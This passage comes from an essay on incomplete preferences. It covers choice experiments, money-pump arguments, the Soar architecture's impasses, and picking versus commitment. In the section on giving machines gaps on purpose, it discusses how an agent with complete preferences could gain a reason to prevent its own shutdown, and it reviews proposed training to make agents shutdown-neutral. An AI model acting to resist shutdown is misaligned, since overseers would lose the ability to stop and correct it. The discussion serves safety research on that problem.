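In the main sample, 39 per cent said at least once that they didn't know, but people gave this answer in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. With more complicated gambles, 76 per cent said it at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti concluded that people were mostly unsure how much risk they wanted to take, rather than unsure about the dictionary. Among subjects who felt sure of the chance of a verb, 36 per cent still skipped at least one comparison, against 43 per cent of those who felt unsure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told another group the exact odds, just as many people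 skipped.

Subjects also answered the same questions without being able to skip or say they were indifferent. Ninety-five per cent of them reversed at least one strict preference. Nielsen and Rigotti treat these reversals as further signs of incomplete preferences, and on that reading 98 per cent of their subjects showed some sign of incompleteness. That figure seems too high, since a careless click can also reverse a preference. They do have evidence that carelessness was not the only cause, because people reversed themselves most on the questions that others most often skipped. But people with complete rankings would also hesitate and make mistakes when two gambles were nearly equal in value.

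Psychologists have also produced reversals by changing how they ask about preferences. Cailloux and Destercke discuss experiments by Amos Tversky and colleagues, who used two methods to find out which of two options people preferred, such as two programmes for cleaning up a polluted beach. One method was to ask directly, and the other was to hide one of the figures for a programme and ask what it would have to be to make the programmes equally good. If someone names a figure better than the real one, she should prefer the other programme. The two methods gave systematically different answers. Perhaps people had no clear preference before anyone asked, but they may also have had one and made predictable errors in stating it as a number.

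Ok and Tserenjigmid study what we could infer from knowing how often an agent chose each option from each menu. Her choices might vary because she is indifferent, is undecided, or sometimes experiments with options she likes less. For example, a diner might rank fish above pasta and pasta above soup, and usually order the best dish available but sometimes the second best. Offered any two of these dishes, she sometimes orders each, just as a diner who ranked none of them would. But when offered all three, she never orders soup, while the diner with no ranking sometimes would.

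Ok and Tserenjigmid warn that passing a test for indifference doesn't prove that someone is indifferent. Someone who chooses x over y 99 times in 100 can pass, although it is more natural to say that she prefers x and occasionally slips. In a standard model of noisy choice, the agent has a definite value for every option and adds a random error each time she chooses. They prove that this agent passes their test for lack of strict preference. The test uses only which options she ever chooses, so it can't distinguish her from someone with gaps in her ranking.

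People may also enjoy leaving a choice to chance. In Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, subjects could choose a lottery with known odds or a bet with unknown odds, or let a random device decide. About half of them used the device more than once, which is hard to reconcile with the usual models of complete preferences. In a follow-up, half of these repeat users would never pay a small amount for the device, as we would expect if they were merely undecided. About a third always paid, apparently because they wanted the randomness itself. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) designed an experiment to separate a taste for mixing from noise and from uncertainty about one's own preferences, and found that less than 15 per cent of observations fitted a taste for mixing.

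### Dislike, effort and preferences still forming

People can postpone because they don't want anything on the menu. The earlier headset experiment included menus with only one headset, so there was nothing to compare, yet 58 people postponed at one or more of these. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left these 58 out of the analysis and kept 86 others in the same group, though they report that the main results hold with the 58 included. Many subjects who said "I'm not choosing now" were therefore not comparing headsets. Dislike doesn't explain why the subject who chose V and Z from other menus postponed, but hers is a single case.

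Effort is harder to rule out. If people postponed because there was too much to read, they would postpone more often on longer menus. Menu length made almost no difference with the headsets, and Gerasimou's subjects postponed less often on longer menus: 12 per cent of the time with two pairs of gift cards, 7 per cent with three and 4 per cent with four. The button for postponing was at the bottom of the list, so on longer menus they often had to scroll to find it. They also did not postpone just to finish sooner. They took about 6 seconds to postpone with two options and 13 with four, so they were probably reading the list.

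All this counts against overload, but comparing just two options can also take effort. A subject may have a complete ranking but need a minute's thought to consult it, and she may gladly pay 30p to avoid thinking. Her choices and delays could be exactly the same as those of someone whose ranking has a gap.

Other subjects may have been working out their preferences during the experiment. Among those who had to choose a headset every time, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5 per cent with each new menu, although they received no new information. Gerasimou divided each subject's 50 decisions into halves and fitted the models again. Among the subjects who could postpone choosing, one of the models fitted 74 well, but only 15 of these had the same best model in both halves and overall. Seventeen went from a ranking with gaps to a complete one, and 8 went the other way. Each half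 contains only 25 decisions, so some of these changes may be due to having less data. Still, it would be rash to treat the 22 per cent of subjects with incomplete preferences as a fixed type of person.

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished tentative incompleteness, which comes from limited information, from assertive incompleteness, which comes from an unresolved conflict of values. Someone who can't choose between a wireless headset and one from a better-known brand may only need to try them on. The princess already knows what is behind both doors, so if she can't rank them, her incompleteness is assertive. An hour of choosing between headsets or gift cards is too short to show whether such a gap would last. A tentative gap also limits prediction while it exists. On the day of the experiment, an observer with a perfect record of the subject's preferences could predict that she would postpone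 choosing between V and Z, but not which one she would take if she had to choose.

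## Whether a rational agent must settle every conflict

Some of the people in these experiments may really have had gaps in their rankings, but they may also have been less than fully rational. If a rational agent has to rank all its options, then the third premise of Newell's argument, that an agent need not have any principle for resolving its conflicts, is false of rational agents. Newell's gap would then be a shortfall that a better agent wouldn't have.

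Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent must be able to rank any two options, even if only as equally good. This requirement is called completeness, and the economist Robert Aumann thought it perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we find it hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, also holds that rational preferences can be incomplete, and Isaac Levi denied that rational choice requires a single ranking. The main argument against them is that a trader could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences.

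### Trading down in two steps

The donor from the small-improvement argument has preferences that a trader might exploit. Her options are an arts gift A = (11, 0), a slightly worse arts gift A⁻ = (10, 0), and a gift to the shelter B = (0, 10). As before, she prefers one gift to another only if every weight on the arts from 0.4 to 0.6 favours it, so she prefers A to A⁻ but can't rank B against either.

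Suppose she holds A, and a dealer offers her B for it. She doesn't prefer A to B, so her preferences allow the swap. The dealer then offers her A⁻ for B, and her preferences allow that too. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with A⁻, a worse arts gift than A, and gets nothing to make up for the loss. She could have kept A by refusing to trade. If she had ranked A and B exactly equal, she would have preferred B to A⁻ and refused the second swap.

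Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) examines this case in detail. He assumes that the donor knows both offers from the start, since someone who loses to a better-informed person need not be irrational. He concedes that the case is weak as it stands, because the donor's preferences permit each swap but don't require it. She may well stop at B, and then the dealer has only exchanged one gift for another.

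### A pump that forces the agent to pay

Gustafsson builds a stronger version by first arguing that the donor should refuse to swap A for B. If she made both swaps, she would knowingly pay for something she could have kept for free, so at least one of her choices must have been irrational. When she swapped B for A⁻, she no longer had A and didn't prefer B to A⁻, so the mistake must have been giving up A. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the agent will actually do later, so giving up A was a mistake even if she would have stopped at B.

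The result is a rule of precaution. An agent shouldn't give up an option for a later choice between a worse version of it and something that it doesn't prefer to it. A cautious donor keeps A and escapes the dealer, but Gustafsson shows that a different series of offers exploits her caution. It needs two more gifts, A⁼ = (9, 0) and B⁻ = (0, 9). She can't rank any of the three arts gifts against either of the shelter gifts. She starts with A and knows that the dealer will make up to four offers:

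| Offer | If she accepts, she leaves with | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ | she gets offer 2 |
| 2 | A⁼ | she gets offer 3 |
| 3 | B | she gets offer 4 |
| 4 | B⁻ | she keeps A |

She works backwards from the end. At offer 4 she can't rank B⁻ against A, so she might take either. At offer 3, refusing B could therefore leave her with B⁻, which is worse, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to B. Being cautious, she would accept B. At offer 2 she is in effect choosing between A⁼ and B, which she can't rank, so she might take either. At offer 1, refusing A⁻ could therefore leave her with A⁼, which is worse, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to A⁻. So she accepts A⁻ straight away, although she could have kept A by refusing all four offers.

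Gustafsson lists everything that his argument relies on. In plainer words:

1. A rational agent works backwards from its later choices, at least at points that it can reach without having chosen irrationally.
2. Knowingly paying for something you could have kept for free is irrational.
3. If an agent can't rank two options, making at least one of them slightly worse leaves them unranked. (Gustafsson stipulates this, to separate a gap from indifference.)
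4. If the gap survives a small worsening of one option, it also survives a small worsening of the other.
5. Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options that the agent can still reach.
6. Giving up an option and then taking a worse version of it, when the agent knew what was coming, breaks some requirement of rationality.
7. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later, though it may depend on what the agent expects.
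8. If a series of choices is irrational and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
9. The series of four offers is possible.
10. If some preferences would force an agent to be irrational in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

The last of these extends the argument to agents who will never meet a dealer. The princess points to a door once, and nobody offers her a trade. Gustafsson thinks this doesn't matter, because being rational shouldn't depend on which situation you happen to be in. Assumption 9 is harder to apply to her, because some outcomes may be unable to occur in the order a pump needs, as Gustafsson grants when discussing a similar pump. Once the tiger has killed her lover, no trade can bring him back, though a dealer could perhaps trade in promises about where she will point.

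Gustafsson suggests that an agent prefers one option to another if it would rank them that way on comparing them. An agent could therefore have complete preferences without storing a ranking for every pair of options. It could work out each ranking when needed, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum.

Even if his argument succeeds, it shows only that a rational princess has some ranking of the two doors. She satisfies completeness whether she puts her lover's life or her rival's defeat first. An observer who knew her two goals and that she was perfectly rational still couldn't predict which door she would point to.

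### A committee with vetoes

An agent can stop the dealer by refusing every swap that isn't a clear improvement. John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment, proposed in 2019 that we think of an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee in which each member can veto a trade. In his example, the committee is choosing a pizza. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. Both will accept a pizza with both toppings in place of any other. But the first member vetoes a swap from pepperoni alone to mushrooms alone, and the second vetoes the reverse, so the committee keeps whichever of the two it already has.

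Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any incomplete preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. Some preferences need more members than others, but the donor's need only two, one who gives the arts a weight of 0.4 and one who gives them 0.6. If both members favour a gift, that gift is also better at every weight in between. When the donor holds A and the dealer offers B, the first member values B at 6 and A at 4.4, and wants to swap. The second values B at 4 and A at 6.6, and vetoes the swap, so the donor keeps A and the money pump never starts.

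The veto rule does badly when the agent must accept an unranked offer to reach a good one. Suppose the donor holds A⁻, and the dealer will offer her B for it and then A for B. If she accepted both offers, she would end up with A, which both members prefer to A⁻. But the second member vetoes the swap from A⁻ to B, so she keeps A⁻. She loses nothing she had, but she misses a sure gain, even if she knew the second offer was coming.

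### Never settling for less than you turned down

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley answers money pumps with resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. His rule lets an agent with gaps in its preferences trade more freely, but the agent must remember the options it has turned down and never choose anything worse than one of them.

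Under this rule the donor may swap A for B or keep A. If she swaps, she has turned down A, so when the dealer offers A⁻, she refuses and keeps B. Either way, she never ends up with A⁻.

The rule also deals with Gustafsson's four offers. If she refuses A⁻ at the start, she can't accept A⁼ next, because it is worse than the A⁻ she turned down. If she then refuses B, she can't accept B⁻ at the end, so she keeps A. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to A or B. Neither is worse than A⁻, and A is better, so she has no reason to accept A⁻ as protection.

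Following the rule never makes her act against a preference if her preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. Suppose it did. Then she has turned down some option P and must now choose between Q and R. The rule forbids Q, because Q is worse than P, but she prefers Q to R. By transitivity R is worse than P too, so everything she could get by giving up P was worse than P. She would have foreseen that and kept P.

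Gustafsson rejects this kind of answer because it conflicts with his fifth assumption. Once the donor has swapped A for B, she can no longer get A, and he regards it as a sunk cost. If she can't rank B against A⁻, then choosing A⁻ is just as rational as choosing B, whatever she used to own.

But the rule only requires her to use her past as a tie-breaker between two options that her preferences leave open. She doesn't have to think that choosing A⁻ would be irrational. If she is certain that she will follow the rule, it is odd that Gustafsson's principle of precaution tells her, at the first of his four offers, to give up a point for the arts to avoid ending with A⁼, which she knows she would never accept. He replies that her certainty would make a difference only if breaking her own policy were irrational, and the fifth assumption rules that out. Someone who doesn't already accept that assumption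 has little reason to give up the point.

Thornley replies that the dispute hardly matters for machines. An engineer who wants an artificial agent to avoid money pumps needs to know whether the agent can stick to a plan, and it clearly can. Whether philosophers would call it irrational for doing so is a separate question. This reply is enough for an engineer, but it doesn't answer Gustafsson, whose argument is about what rationality requires.

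### Petersen's theorems

Thornley's rule works on these examples, but a dealer could invent others. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proved that a rule of the same kind protects an agent in general. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The veto committee isn't invulnerable, because it keeps A⁻ when it could have had A.

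Under Bradley's rule for a single choice, strong maximality, the agent first discards every option that is worse than another available one. It then discards any option it ranks equal to one already discarded, and repeats this step until no more can be discarded. Petersen extended this rule to whole plans, calling the result dynamic strong maximality. From the plans that are acceptable now, the agent may pick any that wasn't worse, at an earlier point, than another such plan. This extra condition only breaks ties, so the agent never has to choose something it likes less.

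An agent that knows what offers are coming and follows this rule is invulnerable, whether it picks its plan afresh at every step or works backwards from its later choices. Petersen also proved that working backwards with Bradley's original rule isn't always enough. When chance affects the outcome, the result for an agent that picks afresh requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Petersen removed that condition for an agent that works backwards.

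The proofs hold even if the agent's preferences aren't transitive, as long as they satisfy what Bradley calls Suzumura consistency, which means that they never form a cycle that includes a strict preference. So gaps in an agent's preferences don't by themselves guarantee that it loses anything. Gustafsson's money pump doesn't contradict this, because it works on an agent that follows his rule of precaution, which Petersen's agent doesn't follow.

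### An agreement to fill the gaps

Wentworth came to think that his committee was unstable. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argued that its members would do better to agree in advance on a more complete ranking. They imagine themselves, John and David, choosing a pizza together. Both like cheese least and sausage most, and they give the other toppings these utilities:

| | John | David |
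|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes, mushroom pizzas would sometimes become anchovy, and anchovy pizzas would sometimes become pepperoni.

Whether they both gain depends on how often each swap comes up. Suppose on 20 evenings out of 100 they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy, and on the other 80 they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, David loses, because he gives up his favourite topping so often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by letting chance decide whether a member gives up his veto. Here John gives his up for certain, and David does so with a probability of one in four. The table shows the average results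 over 100 evenings.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total | David's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 80 | 0 | 120 | 260 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 20 | 80 | 260 | 220 |
| John gives his up, David has a one-in-four chance of doing so | 0 | 80 | 20 | 140 | 280 |

Under the last agreement, they get anchovy as often as before, with 20 more pepperoni pizzas and 20 fewer mushroom pizzas, so both are better off. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either, as with A, A⁻ and B. The agent would keep filling gaps in its preferences until a utility function could describe them.

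They present this as a sketch and list several weaknesses. John and David look ahead when they sign the agreement, but once the trading starts they judge each offer on its own. They must also hold the same beliefs about which offers will come, or they may not find odds that suit them both. A topping neither likes may be worth having because someone else will trade sausage for it.

Thornley objects that the argument considers only the veto rule. An agent that looks ahead and holds A⁻ already accepts B on the way to A, so it has nothing to gain from an agreement. An agent that doesn't look ahead never notices what it missed, so it is under no pressure to change. A far-sighted designer might fill the gaps for it, but could also choose to leave them.

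Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which offers will come. Suppose the donor holds A⁻ and can swap it for B. A coin toss then decides whether the dealer offers her A in exchange. If she would take A, swapping gives her an even chance of ending up with A or B, with average scores of 5.5 for the arts and 5 for the homeless. If she puts a weight of 0.4 on the arts, this gamble is worth 5.2 and A⁻ is worth 4, but if the weight is 0.6, the gamble is worth 5.3 and A⁻ is worth 6. So she can't rank the gamble against A⁻, and Thornley would let her keep A⁻.

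A critic might say that she should swap anyway, because however the coin lands, she gets something that is either better than A⁻ or unranked against it. Thornley shows that this principle would make her preferences circular. Add a still worse shelter gift, B⁼ = (0, 8), which she can't rank against A⁻. Write a gamble on a coin toss as [heads, tails]. The principle then implies that

B⁻ > [B⁼, A] > A⁻ > [A⁼, B] > B⁻.

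At each step, the option on the left is better than the one on the right if the coin lands one way, and the two are unranked if it lands the other way. An agent with those preferences could end up paying to return to the option it started with.

The pizza example is harder for Thornley, because an agent that planned for all 100 evenings would find that keeping both vetoes was worse for both members. It wouldn't need to sign anything, but it would have to drop at least one veto. If it dropped only John's veto, it would act as if it ranked anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Dropping only David's would give pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and dropping both would give pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom. Its preferences would still have gaps, but its choices on these evenings would follow a complete ranking. The two members' preferences don't determine which of the three rankings it would follow.

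### Whether past choices fill the gaps

Some critics think that Thornley's rule gradually does what the agreement does at once. After the donor has swapped A for B, she refuses A⁻ every time, just as she would if she preferred B. Thornley's 2025 paper makes this hard to deny because it defines preferring one option to another as always choosing it. If every tie-break adds an apparent preference, an agent that has made enough choices may appear to rank everything.

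Thornley accepts that some gaps may close in this way, but only if the agent faces a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen. The rule also permits behaviour that no complete ranking could produce. The donor can swap A for B⁻, swap B⁻ back for A, and then refuse to swap A for B. Someone with a complete ranking who was willing to make the first two swaps would have to rank A and B⁻ equally, so she would prefer B to A and make the third swap too.

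Petersen calls this gradual filling of gaps trammelling, and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows what offers may come. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up. But it could have picked either when it set off, and it might pick the other if we put it back at the start.

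Wentworth replied that the difference between what an agent might have chosen and what it does choose does not matter. As he understands Petersen's rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. He is right for an observer who arrives after the agent has picked its plan, but the difference still matters to anyone who has to predict beforehand which plan it will pick.

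Unforeseen offers can fill some gaps. Petersen proved that they never do if they contain no new options, and that there is a limit to how much they can fill even if they do contain new options. Suppose that the options fall into classes, and that the agent can rank any two options in the same class but none from different classes. With no chance events, and under a version of the rule that takes account of surprises, at least as many options as there are classes stay open to a free choice. Roughly, these are the best option in each class.

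The donor's gifts don't fall into classes like that. She prefers both A and B to an arts gift that scores 6, but she can't rank A against B. The gift that scores 6 would have to be in the same class as both. So this limit doesn't apply to her, and it remains unclear how far surprises could fill the gaps in her preferences.

### Giving machines gaps on purpose

Thornley has a practical reason for wanting gaps in preference to last. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he proposed using them to design an artificial agent that pursues its goals well but doesn't resist being switched off. He had proved, under modest conditions, that an agent with complete preferences will rarely lack a preference about when it shuts down. If such an agent is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, making the long run slightly better gives it a reason to prevent shutdown, whereas an agent with a gap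 between the two can still lack a preference after that improvement.

He therefore wants agents to have preferences only between possible runs of the same length. If it will shut down at noon either way, such an agent might prefer earning its user £20 to earning £10. But it would have no preference between shutting down at noon with £10 and shutting down at midnight with £1,000. This gap is much larger than the donor's, because no improvement is big enough to close it. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the chance of each run length. He says its preferences are then complete once it is in use, so the gap need not leave its everyday choices undetermined.

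Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way of training such agents by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. Because an agent couldn't see or remember the lengths it had chosen, it could vary them only by choosing at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026) extended this work to language models.

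The training measures how neutral an agent is by how unpredictable it makes the length of its run. If the agent chooses each length with probability p, the score is

−Σ p log₂ p,

summed over the lengths. With two lengths, the highest score is 1 bit, when the agent chooses each half the time. A second score measures how well it does for whatever length it chooses. An agent that scores perfectly on both is as unpredictable as a coin toss about how long it will run, but an observer who learns the length can predict that it will collect as much as possible in that time.

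In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this neutrality sacrifices too much usefulness. He describes small grid worlds in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to make its run longer. Suppose the short run yields 1 coin and the long run yields 100. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100, while a neutral one presses it half the time and gets 50.5 on average. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score, because it is compared only with agents whose runs are equally long. We can make the loss as large as we like by adding coins to the long run. Thorstad doubts that the danger of agents resisting shutdown is well enough established to justify such losses. His example suggests that gaps can make an agent less useful to whoever built it, not that they make it irrational.

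Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rank shutdown above every other task, however valuable, once the user says "shut down". In Newell's terms this is a goal preference, and an observer who knew of it could predict that the agent would shut down.

### Prediction under each rule

How much an observer can predict about the donor depends on which rule she follows. The table lists the gifts she might end up with in two cases. In the first, she starts with A, and the dealer offers her B for it and then A⁻ for B. In the second, she starts with A⁻, and the dealer offers her B for it and then A for B. In each case she knows both offers in advance.

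| How she chooses | Starts with A | Starts with A⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| Takes each offer by itself, and may pick either of two unranked gifts | A, A⁻ or B | A, A⁻ or B |
| Vetoes any swap that isn't a clear improvement | A | A⁻ |
| Looks ahead and follows Thornley's rule | A or B | A or B |
| Has filled the gap by ranking A above B | A | A |
| Has filled the gap by ranking B above A | B | B |

The veto rule makes her completely predictable even though she hasn't ranked her goals, because the observer needs to know only the rule and what she already has. But the rule works only when there is a status quo, and Thornley points out that some choices have no obvious one. In the princess's choice, for example, no door is the status quo.

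Thornley's rule leaves the donor's first choice open and then limits her later ones. If she holds B and the dealer offers A⁻, an observer who knows that she gave up A can predict that she will refuse. If B was a gift, she has turned nothing down and might accept. Newell's agents never forget, so a description of her knowledge could include what she has turned down. That description would help an observer predict her later choices in a series of trades, but not her first.

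## What produces the choice when goals do not

The donor still makes that first choice, so something in her must produce it. Newell left such cases to the symbol level, the level of programs. He built a system at that level, Soar, with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, and in Soar we can trace how a conflict between goals leads to an action.

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of mechanisms for memory, decisions and learning, to which a programmer adds rules for particular tasks. According to Soar's *Introduction*, people have used it since 1983.

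### How Soar selects an action

A Soar program consists of if-then rules. In each cycle the program takes in data from its sensors, and every rule whose conditions are met fires. This can set off further rules, and the cycle moves on once no more of them fire. Some rules propose actions, which may be mental steps such as recalling a fact. Others compare the proposed actions by creating preferences. The Soar manual defines these kinds:

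| Preference | Meaning |
|---|---|
| acceptable | the action is a candidate |
| reject | the action is not a candidate |
| better, worse | the action beats, or loses to, one other named action |
| best, worst | the action is as good as any other; the action is a last resort |
| indifferent | the action is as good or bad a choice as another one, or as all the others |
| require, prohibit | the agent must, or must not, take the action if it is to achieve its goal |

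A fixed procedure then tries to get down to one action:

1. If the rules require exactly one action and don't prohibit it, select it.
2. Otherwise, collect the acceptable actions.
3. Remove any that a rule prohibits.
4. Remove any that a rule rejects.
5. Remove any that are worse than another candidate.
6. If some of the rest are "best", keep only those.
7. Remove any that are "worst", unless they all are.
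8. If the rest are all indifferent to one another, take one by a preset method, which is normally chance.

If only one action is left after step 4, 5, 6 or 7, the procedure selects it. If it can't select anything, the program has reached an impasse. Soar doesn't require the preferences to be complete, and the procedure doesn't fill gaps by inference. Even if A and B are marked as indifferent, and so are B and C, the program doesn't treat A and C as indifferent unless a rule makes them so.

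### The wet morning as a Soar program

Suppose a program has the traveller's three goals. One rule proposes any transport that will get her to the station before the train leaves, so it proposes the taxi and the bicycle as acceptable options but not walking. A rule for staying dry ranks the taxi above the bicycle, and a rule for posting the parcel ranks them the other way round.

The procedure finds no required action, collects both candidates and removes neither at steps 3 and 4. At step 5 the preferences rank each candidate as worse than the other, so the procedure removes both. In Soar this is a conflict impasse. It can happen because each rule creates its preferences independently, so the preferences can conflict.

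The programmer could have written the same two goals into the rules differently, and the program would then have failed in another way.

| What each goal's rule does | Kind of impasse | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| makes its own option better than the other | conflict | requiring one option, or rejecting or prohibiting the other |
| makes its own option "best" | tie | any preference that favours one option, removes the other or makes them indifferent |
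| requires its own option | constraint failure | withdrawing one of the requirements |

An observer who knew only the traveller's knowledge, goals and possible actions would describe all three programs the same way. But adding a rule that the taxi is better would settle only the tie, because the conflict already includes a rule like that.

Soar's preferences rank actions, whereas Newell's goal preferences rank states of affairs. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1991) remark in *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* that conflicts between goals show up in Soar as problems of managing actions. Two years earlier, Rosenbloom and colleagues had treated preferences such as "better" and "worst" as affecting only how efficiently the program reaches its goal, not whether the result is correct. That makes sense for an agent with one goal and several routes to it, but the traveller's preference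 between two actions also determines which goal she gives up.

### Inside the impasse

When a program reaches an impasse, Soar sets up a subgoal of resolving it. It does this by creating a substate, a separate workspace that records the situation and the actions in contention. The program can then deliberate by searching its memory, asking someone for advice, or trying each action on a copy of the situation.

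Suppose the traveller hasn't yet worked out that her taxi will pass the postbox on Mill Road. If she imagines the ride, she may notice the postbox. The parcel is then no longer a reason to avoid the taxi, and she takes the taxi. So a Soar program can reach an impasse without any conflict of goals, because it hasn't yet used what it knows.

If the taxi passes no postbox, looking ahead doesn't give her a ranking. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) notes that additional preferences can always end an impasse over which action to select, though the Soar manual makes an exception for constraint failures. But the agent may have no grounds for creating those preferences.

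What happens then depends on what else the programmer has put in. If no rule applies in the substate, the program reaches another impasse and creates a substate below it. The stack can grow until it reaches Soar's limit, which is 23 by default. Laird notes that a program can track how long it has been deliberating and make a poor or even random decision if time is short.

The version that Rosenbloom and colleagues described in 1991 came with 55 default rules to keep it from creating empty substates endlessly. For ties, the defaults set up a look-ahead search. When the program lacked the knowledge to resolve a conflict, they rejected all the conflicting actions. Our traveller would reject both the taxi and the bicycle and reach a new impasse. If some other rule had proposed staying at home, and no rule had compared that with another option, she would stay at home instead.

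The world can also end an impasse. Suppose the train leaves at nine and the bicycle ride takes 20 minutes. At 8.41 the rule that proposes transport no longer applies to the bicycle, so the taxi is the only candidate and the procedure selects it. She has taken the taxi without ever having preferred it. (In the manual's example, a program is deciding which of two blocks to move when a child throws one of them out of the window.)

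Outside advice can also produce the choice. *CogRec* (2025) describes a Soar agent that recommends products. When its rules do not settle a decision, it describes the impasse to a large language model and turns the answer into a new rule. If the traveller settled her conflict this way, the weight she gave to the parcel would come from her adviser.

### How one resolution becomes a rule

Soar learns from impasses by chunking. When a substate produces a result that ends the impasse, Soar traces back through the rules that produced it to find the features of the original situation they depended on. Those features become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. Soar also replaces particular objects with variables where it can, so that the rule will apply to similar cases. The next time such a case comes up, the rule fires straight away and the impasse doesn't arise.

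Suppose the traveller's program has a fallback for cases it cannot otherwise decide, which is to reject whichever option comes later in the alphabet. It rejects the taxi, and she cycles. If the fallback used only the two names, the new rule may also reject the taxi whenever the bicycle and the taxi are both candidates. She will then cycle without hesitating on the next wet morning when she has a parcel to post, and an observer who knows the rule can predict this.

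She may also cycle on a wet morning when she has no parcel. The taxi would then have served both of her remaining goals, but the rule eliminates it at step 4, before the procedure compares the options. The rule was a tie-break that reflected none of her goals, and it now prevents her from achieving one of them.

The Soar tutorial *Planning and Learning* gives an example of an overly general rule. In the puzzle it uses, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. One program found that moving one missionary alone from a bank with two of each led to failure. It then learned to reject any move that took one missionary from such a bank, even when a cannibal went along and the crossing was safe. The tutorial also has the program score positions by how many people have crossed. The scores made an ordinary search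 much faster, but they made the program worse when it used chunking, because it stored the misleading scores along with the good ones.

Chunking requires that a substate's decisions would come out the same way if repeated. Laird explains that Soar therefore doesn't use chunking when it decides by numerical preferences, which bias a random selection. If the traveller settled her conflict that way, she would form no new rule and would face the same impasse on the next wet morning.

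### Picking

Step 8 of Soar's procedure comes close to what philosophers call picking. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). An agent chooses when it takes an option because it prefers that option, and picks when it is indifferent between the options but would rather have one of them than none. A shopper who wants tomato soup and finds a shelf of identical cans has to pick, and her goal explains why she takes a can but not why she takes that particular one.

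Her pick is arbitrary as far as her goals are concerned, but it needn't be random, since she may always take the nearest can. Soar has similar settings. According to Soar's *cmd decide*, a programmer can have step 8 always take the first of the indifferent actions, or always the last. Another setting usually takes the action with the highest numerical value and occasionally takes any of them at random. If the random share is 0.1, the default, and there are two actions, it takes the higher-valued one with probability

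0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.95.

An observer who knew the setting could predict these picks very well and learn nothing about what the agent wants.

The princess doesn't fit the definition, because she isn't indifferent. A programmer also shouldn't resolve the traveller's impasse by marking the taxi and the bicycle as indifferent. The Soar tutorial advises using that preference only when one action is known to be no better than another, not when it is unknown which is best.

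We could widen "picking" to cover any selection that the agent's preferences leave open. The princess could then pick by shutting her eyes and moving her hand. Either door would serve something she wanted, so her act wouldn't be pointless like a twitch, but which goal she served would be arbitrary. Tossing a coin wouldn't remove the picking, because she would first have to pick which door went with heads.

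### Committing

Chang thinks agents can do better than this. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) and related work, she distinguishes the reasons we are given from those we create by committing ourselves to something. Suppose the options in Raz's choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist are on a par. On Chang's view, someone who commits herself to music gains a new reason, and may then have most reason to become a clarinettist. A friend with the same talents and tastes could commit himself to law and have most reason to become a lawyer.

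A commitment has this power only when the given reasons don't settle the choice. If law would clearly be better for her, she can't make music the right choice by willing it. Chang contrasts committing with drifting. Someone drifts if, for example, she takes up law because her parents expect it or because it's the easiest next step, without standing behind the choice.

On the day they enrol, the drifter and the committed student look the same. We might tell them apart later, if one keeps going after a bad year and the other moves to whatever is easiest by then. In Newell's terms, commitment adds something very like a goal preference. (Thornley's rule for avoiding money pumps also lets earlier choices limit later ones, but an agent can follow it without coming to favour anything.)

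But it is unclear why the clarinettist committed herself to music and not to law. If she had a reason that favoured committing to music, it looks as if her given reasons hadn't run out after all. If she had none, she seems to have picked her commitment and gained a reason only afterwards. Chang can reply that how a commitment began doesn't affect its force, just as a promise made on a whim still has to be kept. That is a fair defence of what the clarinettist does after committing, but it doesn't explain why she committed to music in the first place, which is what an observer of her old goals would have had to predict.

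If I can create a reason by an act of will, perhaps I can cancel it the same way, whereas a promise can be enforced by the person I made it to. Chang's account requires commitments to be harder to undo than that, and in ordinary life they often are.

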